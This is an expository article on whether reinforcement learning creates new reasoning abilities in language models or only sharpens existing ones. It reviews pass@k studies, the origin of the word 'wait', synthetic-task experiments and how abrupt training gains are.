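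The study also tested distilled models, which had trained on a stronger model's solutions. These models solved problems that their base models could not, even at large $k$. The test can therefore detect new abilities, but it detected none in the models trained with reinforcement learning.

These results don't establish what reinforcement learning can do in general. Most of the mathematics models had trained on GSM8K and MATH, and if a base model can already solve most of its training problems in occasional attempts, training can improve its score without producing new methods. An average over many problems can also fall when a model learns to solve a few new ones but loses the ability to solve a larger number of others.

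Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided that second problem by looking at individual questions. They picked out 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding and got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
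| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems, and almost a quarter of its single attempts at them were correct. But 29 is a small sample, so up to about 10% of all such newly solved problems could still be beyond the base model.

Some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. Du and colleagues trained a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and tracked its features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to recognizable kinds of text. Training mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when the answer had to appear in a prescribed wrapper, but much less when it didn't. Artificially strengthening the same features in the original model, without reinforcement learning, raised its accuracy with the wrapper requirement to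 19.2%. In a later run of 2,000 further steps, accuracy without the requirement also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the answers themselves.

The format of the prompt can distort the comparison even more. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 500 competition problems. It solved 69% when the prompt contained only the question and none when the prompt used DeepSeek's format. Reinforcement learning that started with that format could therefore show a large gain just by restoring what the model could already do.

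### Where does "wait" come from?

Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero reconsider its work more often, but the model it started from, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already did this. Liu and colleagues found these "aha moments," which had seemed to be the clearest sign of new reasoning, when they ran the base model on 500 MATH problems. In one answer, the base model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Reconsidering more often did not necessarily make DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers more accurate.

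*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. It includes 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. One of the trained models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, scored 91.4%, up from 10.8% for its base model, and wrote "wait" only 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. The base model's score was so low partly because of the prompt format. Other phrases that introduce second thoughts, such as "hmm" and "let me check", didn't replace "wait".

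The word "wait" came from training data. Thirteen of 14 models started using it after being finetuned on other models' reasoning, starting from a base model without the habit. In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage, "wait" was almost absent after the main part of pretraining. Its rate rose to 4 uses per 1,000 tokens in a later stage whose data included written-out reasoning, and reinforcement learning then roughly tripled that rate. A different form of reinforcement learning on the same base model didn't increase it.

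This is strong evidence about the word but weaker evidence about checking as a skill, because a model can recheck a calculation without announcing it. Reinforcement learning can also change how a model uses a word it already produced. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into OLMo-3's solutions and found that reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write a phrase of this kind both after an error and when there was no error.

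### Problems the starting model never solved

To test whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning, researchers need problems that the starting model fails even with many attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such a set from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They turned the game into a small new programming language, so no model could have been trained on programs written in it. In one family of problems, the program had to accept only tapes containing a given sequence of colors.

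Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Its average success rate, pooled across all 12,800 attempts, was probably below 0.02%. After reinforcement learning, it solved all 100 problems.

Pass-or-fail rewards alone didn't achieve this, because the model never succeeded and so was never rewarded. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. After that stage, fewer than 0.01% of programs were fully correct, but when the researchers switched to rewarding only full success, the model mastered the whole family. Training first on a related family about matching patterns also worked, but training first on a similarly difficult family about reading colors as numbers didn't. On a harder family, even partial credit never produced a complete solution.

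Reinforcement learning can therefore take a model's abilities well beyond what sampling the starting model would reveal, though in this experiment it needed more information than the final result. This narrows the disagreement with Yue and colleagues, whose models mostly learned from right-or-wrong rewards. The starting model had already been trained further after pretraining, so the experiment compares two stages of post-training rather than a base model with a trained one.

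*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of what a model learns. The researchers pretrained a small transformer on an artificial language whose rules replace one letter with several, or several with one. The task was to shrink a long string to a single letter, and a program could check every step. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a". A model that applies these rules one at a time goes from "bae" to "bc" to "a". A model that has combined them goes from "bae" to "a" in one step, which the researchers call a macro. They also looked for steps that apply two unrelated rules at once.

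The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final letter, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, using valid combined steps built from rules it already knew. These steps were not flukes, since by the end of training the model was mostly reusing ones from earlier checkpoints.

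The token limit complicates the claim of novelty, because the pretrained model might have solved some of the same problems slowly with a higher limit. The clearest change was in the procedure, which the researchers could observe directly. Pass@k alone would not have shown this change.

A model trained only to imitate its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then leveled off. It also produced many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest that this is because imitation copies any bad steps in a successful attempt. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

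The pretraining data also mattered. When it contained about as many shortening steps but fewer of them in a row, the model hardly developed combined steps. A model apparently needs some training in carrying out a procedure before reinforcement learning can compress it.

A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. The model first learned to remove one gate at a time, with invented symbols for the gates. Reinforcement learning then led it to remove several at once. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a simplification that training had never required. It replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which works because "Y xor Y" is always false, and did so correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.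 This makes memorized strings an unlikely explanation.

### When does training find something new?

The two sets of findings may describe different stages of the same training process. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model. Early in training, pass@1024 rose, which they interpret as discovery. It then leveled off while pass@1 kept rising, as the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve. Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink during training, so an early expansion doesn't always occur.

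The first phase is harder to interpret than the second. Most of the problems have short answers, so pass@1024 can rise through guessing. It can also rise because the model learns to finish its answers in the required format. Tang and colleagues describe the discoveries as dormant abilities and treat the knowledge from pretraining as an upper limit.

Size mattered in this experiment. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model reached 72% after 5,200. The smaller model needed an extra reward before it would structure its solutions and verify its answers, but the larger one did both without it. This result resembles the emergence claims of 2022 and has the same weakness, because the experiment included no model of intermediate size.

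*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) gives a more precise account of when new behavior takes hold. The researchers trained very small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on millions of written-out puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time unless the lock has changed, in which case only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the chance that it has changed is 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two, so a good player should switch tools after the second failure. The researchers controlled how often players in the training games made this switch.

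When the games showed the switch fairly often, reinforcement learning usually made the models better at it. When they showed it too rarely, the models learned nothing, and the switch became even rarer, since using the key still earned a reward most of the time. This may explain the shrinking coverage that Yue and colleagues observed.

The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts contained at least one successful switch. Before training, the researchers could calculate the expected number:

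$$E=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-q_j)^G\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups in the whole run, $G$ is the number of attempts in each, and $q_j$ is the chance that one attempt at problem $j$ switches at the right moment and wins. The expression in brackets is the pass@k formula with $k=G$. One in ten runs learned to switch at 10 expected groups, half at about 35, and nine in ten at 80.

With smaller groups, the same number of successes is spread over more groups. Suppose 5% of problems require the switch and the model manages it in 2% of its attempts at those problems. Out of 102,400 attempts across all problems, about 102 will make the switch. In groups of 4, these successes are spread over about 99 groups. In groups of 256, only 20 groups are on such problems, and nearly all of them contain several successes. In the actual experiment, with the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs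 learned to switch with groups of 4 and only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

More training can therefore make a discovery likely when it had seemed impossible. At one level of rarity, no model learned the switch with the usual amount of training. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs did, close to the 15.1 predicted by the formula. The formula also helps explain why partial credit worked on Manufactoria. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and makes 768 attempts per training step will succeed about once every 130 steps. Raising the success rate to one in 1,000 shortens that to about once every 1.3 steps.

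The number 35 applies only to this puzzle and training method, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula on a large pretrained model. They tried to prepare a test with OLMo-3-7B, but the model couldn't play whole games reliably. Estimating $q_j$ would also be difficult for a hard research problem, because even the largest practical sample might contain no successes.

### How sudden were the changes?

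DeepSeek's developers describe the "aha moment" as a sudden increase in how often the model wrote "wait" when reconsidering its work. Counting a word doesn't involve all-or-nothing scoring, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the increase. But the base model already used the word in the same way, so the increase is weak evidence that the trained model began to reason differently.

Accuracy and solution length also jumped around step 8,200 of the same run. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jump to the maximum length, which the developers had just doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. This gave the model room to finish longer solutions, but someone looking only at the curve could have mistaken the jump for a new ability.

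Part of the steady growth in length may also come from the training method. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides an answer's effect on training by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does, which encourages longer wrong answers. When they removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing longer.

The internal changes that Du, Tang and colleagues tracked were small and gradual, although about 86% of them happened in the first 50 steps. They found no sudden reorganization that would suggest a change of process.

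The Manufactoria model did change abruptly. After the switch to pass-or-fail rewards, it wrote fully correct programs less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, meaning sudden success after a long period of training with little visible progress. This metric counts a program as correct only if it passes every test case. The share of test cases passed had risen early and leveled off long before the jump. It had done the same on the harder family that the model never solved, so it was a poor predictor of which family the model would master.

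Reinforcement learning can produce a long plateau and then a sudden rise even under a continuous metric. Suppose a model has two ways of answering a question, one always right and one always wrong, and chooses the right one with probability $p$. In the simplest form of the training, each update raises the log-odds of the right choice by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. The model learns slowly while it has few successes to learn from, and faster as they become more common. A model that goes from 0.1% to 90% spends 88% of that time below 1%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, reduces this to 63%. The jump in $p$ is real, but the model had both ways of answering from the start, so a sudden rise can't show whether reinforcement learning created a procedure or made an existing one more frequent.

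The clearest change of process was more gradual. In the artificial language, macros started to become common after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule steps only at around 12,500. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a phase transition, but it took thousands of iterations. They counted each kind of step, so the measurement doesn't depend on whether the final answer was right.

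Of 210 runs on the key-and-hammer puzzles, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. A coarse test can't explain this sharp division between runs, because the researchers calculated the probability of switching exactly instead of sampling. The division resembles the clusters that Zhao, Qin and colleagues found when they trained the same small networks from many seeds, but it doesn't show how quickly a successful run changed. In one successful run, the probability of switching for one obstacle rose by 93 percentage points even though the model had never tried the switch on that obstacle during reinforcement learning. It had apparently learned a general rule from its successes with the others.
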